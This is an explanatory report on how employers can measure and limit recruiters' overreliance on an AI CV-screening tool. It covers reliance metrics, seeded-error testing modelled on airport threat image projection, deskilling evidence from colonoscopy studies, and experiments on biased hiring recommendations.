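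The 84% agreement rate overstates how much recruiters relied on the tool. In 510 cases, they had already given the same answer before they saw its advice, so it can't have persuaded them. Agreement also rises when a tool improves, even if its users check every recommendation perfectly. The override rate that NIST suggests in its Playbook has the same weaknesses, because it is 100% minus the agreement rate, or 16% here.

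The switch fraction deals with the first problem by counting only cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. Recruiters disagreed with the tool 290 times and switched to its answer 162 times, so the fraction is 56%. Calculating it requires a first answer from the recruiter. The fraction measures the tool's influence, but it doesn't distinguish the 120 switches that corrected a mistake from the 42 that created one. If recruiters had instead accepted all 140 wrong answers that contradicted theirs and only 22 of the 150 right ones, the fraction would still be 56%, but their final accuracy would be 59% instead of 83.5%.

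Some researchers instead report accuracy within the disagreements, which is 218 out of 290, or 75%. This accounts for whether decisions were correct, but it doesn't show whether recruiters tend to accept bad advice or ignore good advice.

### Weight of advice

If the tool gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100 instead of a recommendation, recruiters could move part of the way towards it. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

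(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a recruiter first gives an applicant 40, sees the tool's score of 80 and settles on 50, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the recruiter ignored the advice, and 1 means the recruiter adopted it completely. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review is inverted and would give 4 for this recruiter.

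*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice from sources described as poor, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for descriptions that suggested high quality. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates, which means giving advice a weight of 0.5, usually improves accuracy, so people generally gave advice too little weight by that standard. But 0.5 isn't the right target for every tool, because the best weight depends on how accurate the tool and the recruiter are, and the formula includes neither.

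The average can also mislead. If half the recruiters ignore the tool and half copy its score, their average weight is 0.5, the same as if every recruiter had given equal weight to the tool's score and their own. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* raises this concern about earlier research. The average also depends on whether it includes people who don't change their answers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the average weight was 0.51 among people who revised their portfolios and 0.41 once the researchers included the 77 who didn't.

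*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out another difficulty, which arises when the first estimate is close to the advice. A recruiter who goes from 78 to 84 after seeing a score of 80 has a weight of 3. If nine other cases have weights of 0.3, this one raises the average from 0.3 to 0.57, although the recruiter moved by only six points. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case drops out. Researchers often replace values above 1 with 1 and negative values with 0, but that can hide how strongly some people react.

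Numerical estimates show the size of mistakes, which right-or-wrong decisions can't. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in DNA testing. In 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

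### Wrong-advice acceptance rate

The wrong-advice acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts. In the example, recruiters accept 102 of 200, or 51%. The employer needs to know the right decision in each case but doesn't need the recruiter's first answer, so recruiters can work as usual during the test.

This is the best single measure of whether human review works as a safeguard, since it shows how many of the tool's errors reach applicants. It is a poor measure of how many errors the tool adds, because in 60 of the 102 cases recruiters had already made the same mistake on their own. The tool caused only the other 42, assuming recruiters would otherwise have kept their first answers.

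Some of the 60 shared mistakes may still reflect overreliance, though. The CV may have plainly contradicted the recommendation, and a recruiter who saw the tool agree had less reason to look again. Raees and Papangelis describe one school of research that counts all shared mistakes as overreliance and another that excludes them, which explains much of the difference between published rates.

The rate also counts an unlucky decision as a bad one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that following advice can be the best choice given the available information, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The forged degree certificate is an example. An employer can reduce this problem by testing recruiters only on errors that a careful reader of the CV could find.

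Finally, the employer should report underreliance, the rate at which recruiters reject correct advice. In the example, they reject it 30 times out of 600, or 5%. A single score that combines overreliance and underreliance can hide a problem with one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

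### Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use the first answer to separate the system's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer:

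RSR = 98 ÷ 140 = 0.70

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer:

RAIR = 120 ÷ 150 = 0.80

An RSR below 1 indicates overreliance and a RAIR below 1 indicates underreliance. Someone who always accepts the tool's advice has an RSR of 0 and a RAIR of 1, while someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Averaging the two measures would give both people 0.5, so the measures should stay separate.

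Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI system's advice. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the system. RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it, although the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. RSR hardly changed, from 72% without the highlighting to 69% with it. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement in RAIR.

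One weakness of these measures is that people choosing between two answers can be right by luck. The participants' first answers about the hotel reviews were right only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, so many of the right answers they gave up were probably guesses. Giving up a guess for a generally reliable tool's advice is sensible, but it lowers RSR.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already worked through a problem may rely less on the advice that follows. If recruiters normally see the recommendation and the CV together, an RSR of 0.70 in the test may therefore be too favourable. The employer could instead collect the two answers weeks apart, as Rosbach and colleagues did, but recruiters may then change their minds for reasons unrelated to the tool. A comparison group that judges the same CVs twice without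 advice would show how often that happens.

Published rates of overreliance are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Rosbach and colleagues divide the number of right answers that people abandoned by all assisted judgements, which in the example gives 42 out of 800, or 5%. In their review, Raees and Papangelis divide the same number by all initial disagreements, giving 42 out of 290, or 14%. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives 42 out of 140, or 30%. A supplier advertising a 5% rate and a critic reporting 30% may therefore have found the same behaviour.

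### Overreliance alongside a net benefit

The recruiters in the example clearly overrely on the tool. They give up three in ten of their right answers when it contradicts them, and half of its errors get past them. Yet they are more accurate with it:

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 590 | 73.8% |
| Tool alone | 600 | 75.0% |
| Recruiters with the tool | 668 | 83.5% |

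The tool's advice corrects 120 of the recruiters' mistakes and introduces 42, a net gain of 78 over the recruiters alone. To find out whether the recruiters improve on the tool alone, Schemmer and colleagues compare the wrong advice that people rightly resist with the right advice that they wrongly reject:

RSR × 140 > (1 − RAIR) × 150

The left side is 98 and the right side is 30, so the recruiters add 68 right decisions to the tool's 600. This gain depends on the tool being wrong a quarter of the time. If it were wrong one time in twenty, the same habits would leave the recruiters slightly less accurate than the tool alone.

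Overreliance and a net benefit can therefore coexist. The benefit doesn't cancel the harm, because the 120 corrected decisions and the 42 new mistakes concern different applicants.

### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

The recruiters made 72 mistakes in cases where either they or the tool had the right answer, following bad advice 42 times and rejecting good advice 30 times. Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell whether such people follow a system too often or follow it in the wrong cases. Their method compares actual performance with that of an imaginary ideal judge, who must choose between the person's first answer and the system's advice. For the example, the calculation goes like this:

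1. The better of the two alone, here the tool, is right 75% of the time. This is the baseline.
2. With hindsight, the ideal judge picks the right answer in all 290 disagreements. Adding the 450 cases where both were right gives 740 out of 800, or 92.5%. Nothing can rescue the 60 cases where both were wrong.
3. Now the ideal judge has to follow the tool as often as the recruiters did, in 162 of the 290 disagreements. The tool was right in only 150 of them, so the judge makes 12 mistakes and scores 728, or 91.0%.
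4. The recruiters actually scored 668, or 83.5%.

The gap between 92.5% and 91.0% is the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often. The gap between 91.0% and 83.5% is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. (Discrimination here does not refer to unfair treatment of groups.) Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 17.5 points, the distance from the baseline to the best possible score. The reliance loss is then 9% of the possible improvement and the discrimination loss is 43%.

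A campaign urging recruiters to be more sceptical would thus address the smaller problem. If recruiters followed the tool less often but no more selectively, they would also reject more good advice. They need help recognising which recommendations are wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suggested that explanations caused people to overrely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the loss. Most came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment they reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge would have gained little by considering their answers as well, so a low score in such a test is weak evidence about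 the people taking it.

The method can also weight mistakes by how serious they are. An employer could, for example, count a wrongly rejected applicant as twice as bad as an unnecessary interview. But hindsight makes the ideal judge unrealistically good, since some errors cannot be detected from the CV. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate, in which the judge sees only broad types of case and chooses the option with the better expected result for each type.

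Pooling all the recruiters is also a simplification. If half always followed the tool and half never did, the pooled rate could look nearly ideal even though every recruiter's own rate was far from ideal. Guo and colleagues avoid this by requiring the ideal judge to follow the tool at the same rate as each person.

### Choosing a measure

| The employer's question | Measure | Data needed | Result in the example |
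|---|---|---|---|
| How do recruiters feel about the tool? | Trust questionnaire | Ratings | None |
| How often do decisions match the tool's advice? | Agreement fraction | Advice and final answers | 84% |
| How much does the tool change recruiters' answers? | Switch fraction, or weight of advice for scores | Advice, first and final answers | 56% |
| How many of the tool's errors get past recruiters? | Wrong-advice acceptance rate | Advice, final answers and right answers | 51% |
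| Do recruiters keep right answers when the tool is wrong? | RSR | All of these, with first answers | 0.70 |
| Do recruiters accept correction when they are wrong? | RAIR | The same | 0.80 |
| Should training address how often they follow the tool, or when? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | The same | 1.5 and 7.5 points |

An employer that can't collect recruiters' first answers should use the wrong-advice acceptance rate together with the rate at which recruiters reject right advice. If it can collect them, RSR and RAIR are worth the extra effort because they show which mistakes the tool introduced. However, only about seven of each recruiter's 40 CVs count towards RSR, so the figures describe the group and can't fairly rank individuals.

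### Free text and agents' actions

All the measures of right and wrong reliance assume that someone can mark each piece of advice as right or wrong. But some outputs, such as a job advertisement drafted with a chatbot, have no single right version. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely explored measures for this kind of output.

One workable approach is to divide the draft into checkable statements. If a draft contains ten false statements about the job and four remain in the published version, the manager's wrong-advice acceptance rate is 40%. This measure would catch an invented salary or an unnecessary degree requirement, but not a dull advertisement or a missing benefit. The chat log can't make up for this limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversations record what users say next, but not most of their beliefs and later decisions.

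For checking tasks like this one, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend signal detection theory, which separates the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to object. The usual measure of that ability is

d′ = z(share of false statements flagged) − z(share of true statements flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one manager flags 80% of the false statements and 50% of the true ones, and another flags 60% and 5%. The first catches more errors, but d′ is 0.84 for the first manager and 1.90 for the second, who is much better at telling true from false.

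When nobody can mark individual statements, the employer can have independent assessors grade the finished work without knowing who used AI. The difficulty is that the chatbot may be able to do the whole job. Peh and colleagues therefore measure how often its unedited output would pass, which they call the AI floor. If c is that rate and P is the person's own pass rate with the AI, the floor reduces the information a task gives about the person to a fraction

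1 − c/P

of what it would otherwise be. Suppose the chatbot's unedited advertisements pass 60% of the time and a manager's pass 80% of the time. The fraction is 0.25, so the employer would need about four times as many advertisements to judge the manager equally precisely. It would also have to measure the floor again whenever the model changes, and to include cheap tricks such as asking the chatbot to check its own work. Peh and colleagues add a test of the person's understanding with the AI switched off. The manager might have to explain, for instance, why the job needs each listed qualification.

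An agent's actions need a slightly different approach, because there may be many good ways to arrange 50 interviews. The employer can more easily specify which actions would be unacceptable, such as inviting someone the recruiter rejected or sending one applicant's CV to another. It can then calculate the share of unacceptable actions that recruiters approve and the share of acceptable ones that they block. It should separately count unacceptable actions that the agent took without asking for approval, because recruiters had no chance to stop them. The fault in those cases lies in the agent's permissions, so training the recruiters wouldn't help.

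## Running an overreliance assessment in an organisation

The results from the 800 judgements depend on someone having known beforehand that 200 of the tool's recommendations were wrong. Preparing such a set of cases is most of the work in an overreliance assessment, and no calculation afterwards can make up for a careless set. The employer would go through these steps:

1. Choose decisions in which accepting a wrong recommendation does harm.
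2. Establish the right answer for each test case.
3. Collect realistic errors.
4. Place them among ordinary cases.
5. Record what recruiters decide, both before and after they see the advice if possible.
6. Analyse the results, including how uncertain they are.
7. Compare them with limits that managers signed before the test.
8. Repeat the test on a schedule and after every change to the tool.

### Choosing cases and establishing right answers

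Interviews expose candidates who were wrongly advanced but not those who were wrongly rejected, so the employer might make seven of the ten wrong recommendations shown to each recruiter "reject" and three "advance". It should keep some wrong "advance" recommendations, or recruiters will learn that "advance" is always the safe answer.

The employer can get the right answers from the same kind of blind reading as in the bias check, in which two experienced recruiters judge each CV against written criteria. Neither should take the test, and a third recruiter should settle any disagreement. If the three still can't agree, the employer should drop the CV and report how many it dropped, because a test without disputed cases is easier than the real job.

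The best errors to use are ones the tool has made, which the employer can take from complaints, attack tests and bias tests. If there are too few, the employer can write some. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI use, use code to insert errors into an AI's draft after the model has replied. They first tried instructing the model to state a falsehood, but it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. Their errors either add something the source doesn't contain or leave out something relevant, both of which are common in machine-written summaries. For the CV tool, that could mean crediting an applicant with a certificate she doesn't have or omitting her best qualification.

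They also place true but surprising statements next to the errors, so that people get no credit for objecting to everything. The employer could include some correct recommendations that look odd, such as advancing a former chef who has retrained as an accountant.

### Closed files, live cases and what to announce

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real or realistic cases to see whether reviewers catch it. The employer can seed errors in the live queue or in closed files, which are past applications that recruiters judge in a test session.

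Testing recruiters on closed files is safe and lets the employer ask for a first answer before showing the recommendation. But recruiters know they are being tested and will probably read more carefully than usual. Live seeds show how recruiters normally work, but the employer can use only a few. One a month for each recruiter gives 240 a year and raises the share of wrong recommendations a recruiter sees from 5% to about 7%.

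Doing both and comparing the results helps to identify why recruiters miss errors. If recruiters catch 80% of errors in the session and 50% in the live queue, they can recognise errors but lack the time or attention to look for them. If they catch 50% in both, they probably don't know what to look for.

The employer should tell recruiters that it seeds errors, but not when. A secret programme would give the most natural results until someone found out, and recruiters might then distrust the employer as well as the tool. Data-protection law or an agreement with staff representatives may also require notice.

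Seeded errors must never affect a real applicant. Changing the recommendation on a real person's CV would put that person at risk for the sake of the test, so live seeds should be invented applicants, with some further precautions:

- The software keeps a list of the seeds that recruiters can't see, and blocks any email, interview or report about them.
- A coordinator removes each seed as soon as the recruiter has decided, and tells the recruiter whether the decision was right.
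- If a shortlist has a fixed number of places, a strong invented applicant can push out a real one. The recruiter therefore reviews the shortlist after the seed is gone and before any rejection goes out.
- The coordinator keeps seeds out of the selection rates used to check for bias, and out of any records used to adjust the tool.
- If the coordinator is away, seeding stops.

### The airport precedent

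Airports have seeded errors into live work for years. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which they almost never find, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. This gives the screener regular feedback and the airport a hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

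In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners had detected 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for oversampling missed threats, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic because the threat appeared to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. The figure was 8% when the software had placed the threat in a bag and 65% when it had placed it among loose items in a tray.

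Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They still consider the scores useful for comparisons, because screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. The employer should likewise treat its results as better evidence of change between rounds than of the true rate. It can also check beforehand that the seeds are realistic by mixing 20 of them with 20 genuine errors and asking a recruiter who isn't taking part to pick out the seeds. If she does much better than chance, the seeds need rewriting.

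The US experience shows how such a programme can decay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in *Aviation Security* (2016). The TSA screens passengers at nearly 440 airports. In 2013 almost 14% of airports submitted no projection results. The TSA had turned projection off on some new machines because of software problems, and some older machines needed someone to upload the results by hand. The agency also did not analyse the results nationally for trends.

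The TSA also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. It hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and one small airport told GAO that it struggled to find testers its screeners wouldn't recognise. An employer whose 20 recruiters share an office has the same problem. It should use each invented applicant only a few times, within a few days, and have someone from outside the department run the seeding.

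None of this shows that projection makes flights safer. The TSA keeps its scores secret, and GAO later noted that in 2017 covert tests by government inspectors still found deficiencies in screeners' performance.

### Recording the decisions

The closed-file session follows the 800-judgement example, in which participants answer once before the advice and again after it. This is the usual method in research, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. However, 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, so the employer can't assume that published results apply to experienced recruiters.

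In the live queue, recruiters should see the recommendation when they normally would, and the software records only their final answer. For each decision, the record should also contain the tool's version, the time taken, whether the recruiter opened the CV, and a code in place of the recruiter's name.

### What 200 wrong recommendations can show

In the closed-file example, recruiters accepted 102 of 200 wrong recommendations, or 51%. If the 200 decisions were independent, the 95% margin would be

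1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 200) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points either way. But each recruiter made ten of these decisions, and a recruiter who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next. Statisticians express this as a correlation between answers from the same person. If m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 cases give only as much information as about 105 independent ones (200 / 1.9). The margin of error grows to about 10 points, and the true rate could plausibly be from 41% to 61%.

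Adding more cases per recruiter has limited benefit. If each of the 20 recruiters saw 20 wrong recommendations, the 400 cases would provide about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the margin would still be 8 points. Even an unlimited number of cases from these recruiters would provide no more information than 200 independent ones.

The wider margin applies to conclusions about recruiters in general, including those the employer hires next year. If the employer only wants to know how its present 20 recruiters are doing, and all of them took part, a margin of 7 points is about right.

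The choice of CVs also adds uncertainty. If everyone judges the same ten wrong recommendations, one unusually obvious error can lower the acceptance rate by several points. Preparing 50 wrong recommendations and showing each to four recruiters would be better.

### Adjusting for how often the tool is really wrong

A quarter of the recommendations in the test were wrong, compared with an expected one in twenty in real use. At that lower rate, the test would need 4,000 judgements to include 200 wrong recommendations. At five minutes per CV, each recruiter would need nearly 17 hours instead of a little over three. The employer can avoid this by testing with more errors and reweighting the results to match the expected error rate.

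In the test, recruiters' final answers were right in 95% of the cases where the tool was right (570 of 600) and in 49% of those where it was wrong (98 of 200). If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the recruiters' accuracy with the tool is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.927

The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 75% for recruiters alone, based on first answers that were right in 75% of one kind of case and 70% of the other.

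| Who decides | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy if the tool is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 74% | 75% |
| Tool alone | 75% | 95% |
| Recruiters with the tool | 84% | 93% |

At the real error rate, recruiters would correct 294 of the tool's 600 errors over 12,000 applications but wrongly overrule 570 right recommendations.

The recruiters may still be worth keeping. If most of those 570 decisions give an interview to someone the tool had rightly rejected, they take up some of the interviewers' time, while many of the 294 corrections save a good applicant from rejection. The employer should count unsuitable applicants interviewed and good applicants rejected separately before deciding what its recruiters add.

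Reweighting also assumes that recruiters would behave the same way if errors were rare, which is probably false. In one experiment from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for certain letters using boxes drawn by a simulated model. As the boxes became more accurate, people became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, although even then they did worse than people working without it.

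Reliability can also make people less likely to reject right recommendations. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people generally depend on a system more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. So the employer should recalculate with less favourable assumptions. If recruiters in real use accept 70% of wrong recommendations instead of 51%, and reject 2% of right ones instead of 5%, their accuracy rises to nearly 95%, but the number of the tool's errors they accept rises from 306 to 420 a year.

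Live seeds are the best check on the assumption, because recruiters meet them at something close to the real error rate.

### Signals from everyday work

The employer can use the tool's log to check every week, with almost no effort, how often recruiters accept or override recommendations. A sudden change is worth investigating, but the override rate itself is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when this took extra effort. If the employer starts to require a written reason for every override, the override rate may therefore fall even though the tool hasn't improved.

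The share of overrides that were correct is more useful to know than the override rate. At the reweighted rates, recruiters would override 864 recommendations a year, or 7%, but only 294 of those overrides, about a third, would be correct. The 7% rate alone would look healthy for a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. An experienced colleague could judge 30 overrides a quarter without knowing which answer came from the tool.

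Time per decision can reveal recruiters who have stopped reading. The employer could time a few careful readers and then count the decisions made in less than half that time. A quick decision may still be careful, since the first line of a CV sometimes shows that the applicant lacks a required licence. Accepting a recommendation without opening the CV is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

The most valuable routine check is a blind second reading. Each month, software draws 50 recommendations at random, regardless of what the recruiter decided, and an experienced colleague judges the CVs without seeing the recommendation or the decision. This can find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed, and it estimates the tool's real error rate, which is needed for the reweighting. It also helps actual applicants, provided the employer holds rejections for a few days so that it can reverse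 mistaken ones.

A second reading of sampled recommendations can't replace seeding. Only about 30 of the 600 recommendations drawn in a year would be wrong, so the estimated share of wrong recommendations that recruiters accepted would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The second reader also makes mistakes. If she misjudges 3% of CVs, she will flag about 17 right recommendations as wrong, along with 29 that really are. More than a third of the apparent errors would then be her mistakes, and the employer would count recruiters as overreliant for accepting good advice. A third person should check every case she flags.

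### Periods without the tool, and lost skill

The best-known evidence that people may lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for marking suspicious growths. Once the system was in place, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

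The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the AI system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a worrying result, but the design can't show that AI caused it. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. A national screening programme was suspended, which freed capacity, and the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients were also different, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Even with AI, doctors found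 adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Lost skill could explain that, but so could a change in patients or workload that affected all examinations.

The drop was also larger among the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. As with the recruiters, 1,443 examinations by 19 people provide less evidence than 1,443 independent ones. The range of 1.6 to 10.5 doesn't account for this, although a separate analysis that allowed for differences between doctors also found a decline.

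A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the inexperienced doctors' first and last rates.

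Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Skill may therefore dip during regular use and recover afterwards. But some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last period, and ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss. Replying to letters about the Polish study, its researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

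In one of those letters, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the system off. This is sensible even if the Polish result is wrong, because the employer needs people who can work when the tool fails. Every six months, each recruiter could judge 20 closed files without the tool. With the same 20 recruiters each time, chance could explain a fall of up to about 6 percentage points in their accuracy. The first round should happen before the tool arrives. An employer that has already used it for two years has lost that baseline and can only measure change from now on.

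### Quotas and blame

If managers set a target for the override rate, staff can meet it without checking the tool's recommendations. Suppose the employer tells recruiters to override at least 5% of recommendations because the tool is wrong 5% of the time. The easiest way to comply is to override 5% at random and accept the rest. Across 12,000 applications, this would meet the target but correct 30 errors and create 570 new ones.

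Blaming individuals does similar damage. Ten wrong recommendations per recruiter are far too few to judge anyone. If all 20 recruiters had the same true acceptance rate of 51%, luck alone would lead about one of them to accept eight or more of the ten, and about one to accept two or fewer. The employer would discipline the first and praise the second for a difference due to chance. An earlier GAO report, also called *Aviation Security*, warned in 2005 that covert test results alone can't measure any individual screener's performance.

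Recruiters who fear punishment will also warn each other about seeded errors, and will stop reporting errors they noticed too late. So the employer should report results for groups and give individuals their own results privately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the AI must not harm anyone's career where the organisation measures staff by throughput. A recruiter whose bonus depends on CVs per hour loses money by reading carefully.

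### Setting limits

Managers can choose a limit more easily by thinking about the number of people affected than about percentages. If they decide that recruiters may accept at most 150 of the tool's 600 errors a year, the wrong-advice acceptance rate must be no more than 25%. Whoever approves that limit should be able to explain it to a person affected by one of those 150 errors.

Because of the margin, recruiters pass only if the whole range is below the limit. They fail if the whole range is above it, as they do at 41% to 61%. If the limit lies within the range, the result is inconclusive and the employer needs more cases. In the example, recruiters rejected 5% of correct recommendations, with a range of about 3% to 10%, which would be inconclusive against a limit of 4%.

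All the limits in the one-page template below are illustrative, and an employer with different jobs or a different tool should choose its own.

| Item | What the employer does | Limit | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests "advance" and "reject" recommendations for all job types | | |
| Responsibility | An executive signs the limits, and someone outside recruitment runs the tests | | |
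| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 closed files per recruiter each year, and one live seed per recruiter each month | 25% | A second recruiter reads every rejection until a retest passes |
| Right recommendations rejected | The same closed files | 4% | Review the overrides for a shared misunderstanding of the criteria |
| Tool's real error rate | Blind second reading of 50 random cases a month | 7% over six months | Notify the supplier, and suspend the tool for the job types affected |
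| Applicants wrongly rejected | The same second reading, before rejections go out | None | Reopen each application |
| Recommendations accepted without opening the CV | Weekly check of the log | 2% | Ask recruiters why, and check their workload first |
| Overrides that were right | 30 judged blind each quarter | At least half | Discuss examples with all recruiters, without names |
| Accuracy without the tool | 20 closed files per recruiter every six months | 6 points below the baseline | Schedule regular days without the tool, and retest after three months |
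| Changes to the tool | New closed-file test before the new version goes live | The same limits | Keep the old version, or work without the tool |
| Repeated failure | Two failed tests in a row on wrong recommendations accepted | | Suspend the tool until the executive approves a new plan |

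## Making human review catch the system's errors

The employer's protections against hidden text, bias and runaway agents all leave some decisions to a recruiter. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

The AI Act relies on the same idea. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that human oversight under Article 14 has to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so a recruiter should notice discrimination too. This is hard because there is often no agreed unbiased answer for a single CV to compare with the recommendation.

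### Do reviewers correct a biased tool?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran the experiment in which people copied simulated racial preferences up to 90% of the time. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four real contenders were about equally good, so any sensible shortlist had two people from one group and one from the other. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

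| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Shortlists with two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even among those who called the recommendations poor, choices shifted by about 45 percentage points when every recommendation went to non-White candidates.

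The 90% figure is less extreme than it sounds, because only the third place on each shortlist was in dispute. When the AI recommended only White candidates, participants selected about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others. The ratio of these selection rates was still only 0.58, compared with 0.99 without AI. Because the candidates were so evenly matched, the experiment shows only that a biased tool can sway close decisions. People might still not follow its recommendations if that meant rejecting a clearly better candidate.

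In a Joint Research Centre study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. About a third of the professionals had no advice, another third used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

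The professionals mostly ignored the advice. They chose the most strongly recommended applicants only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and they followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. But the generic system's biases still influenced their choices. Without advice, both men and women favoured female applicants. With the generic system, the men favoured male applicants, and participants chose Italians less often. The fair system removed the gender preference, but German participants still preferred Germans.

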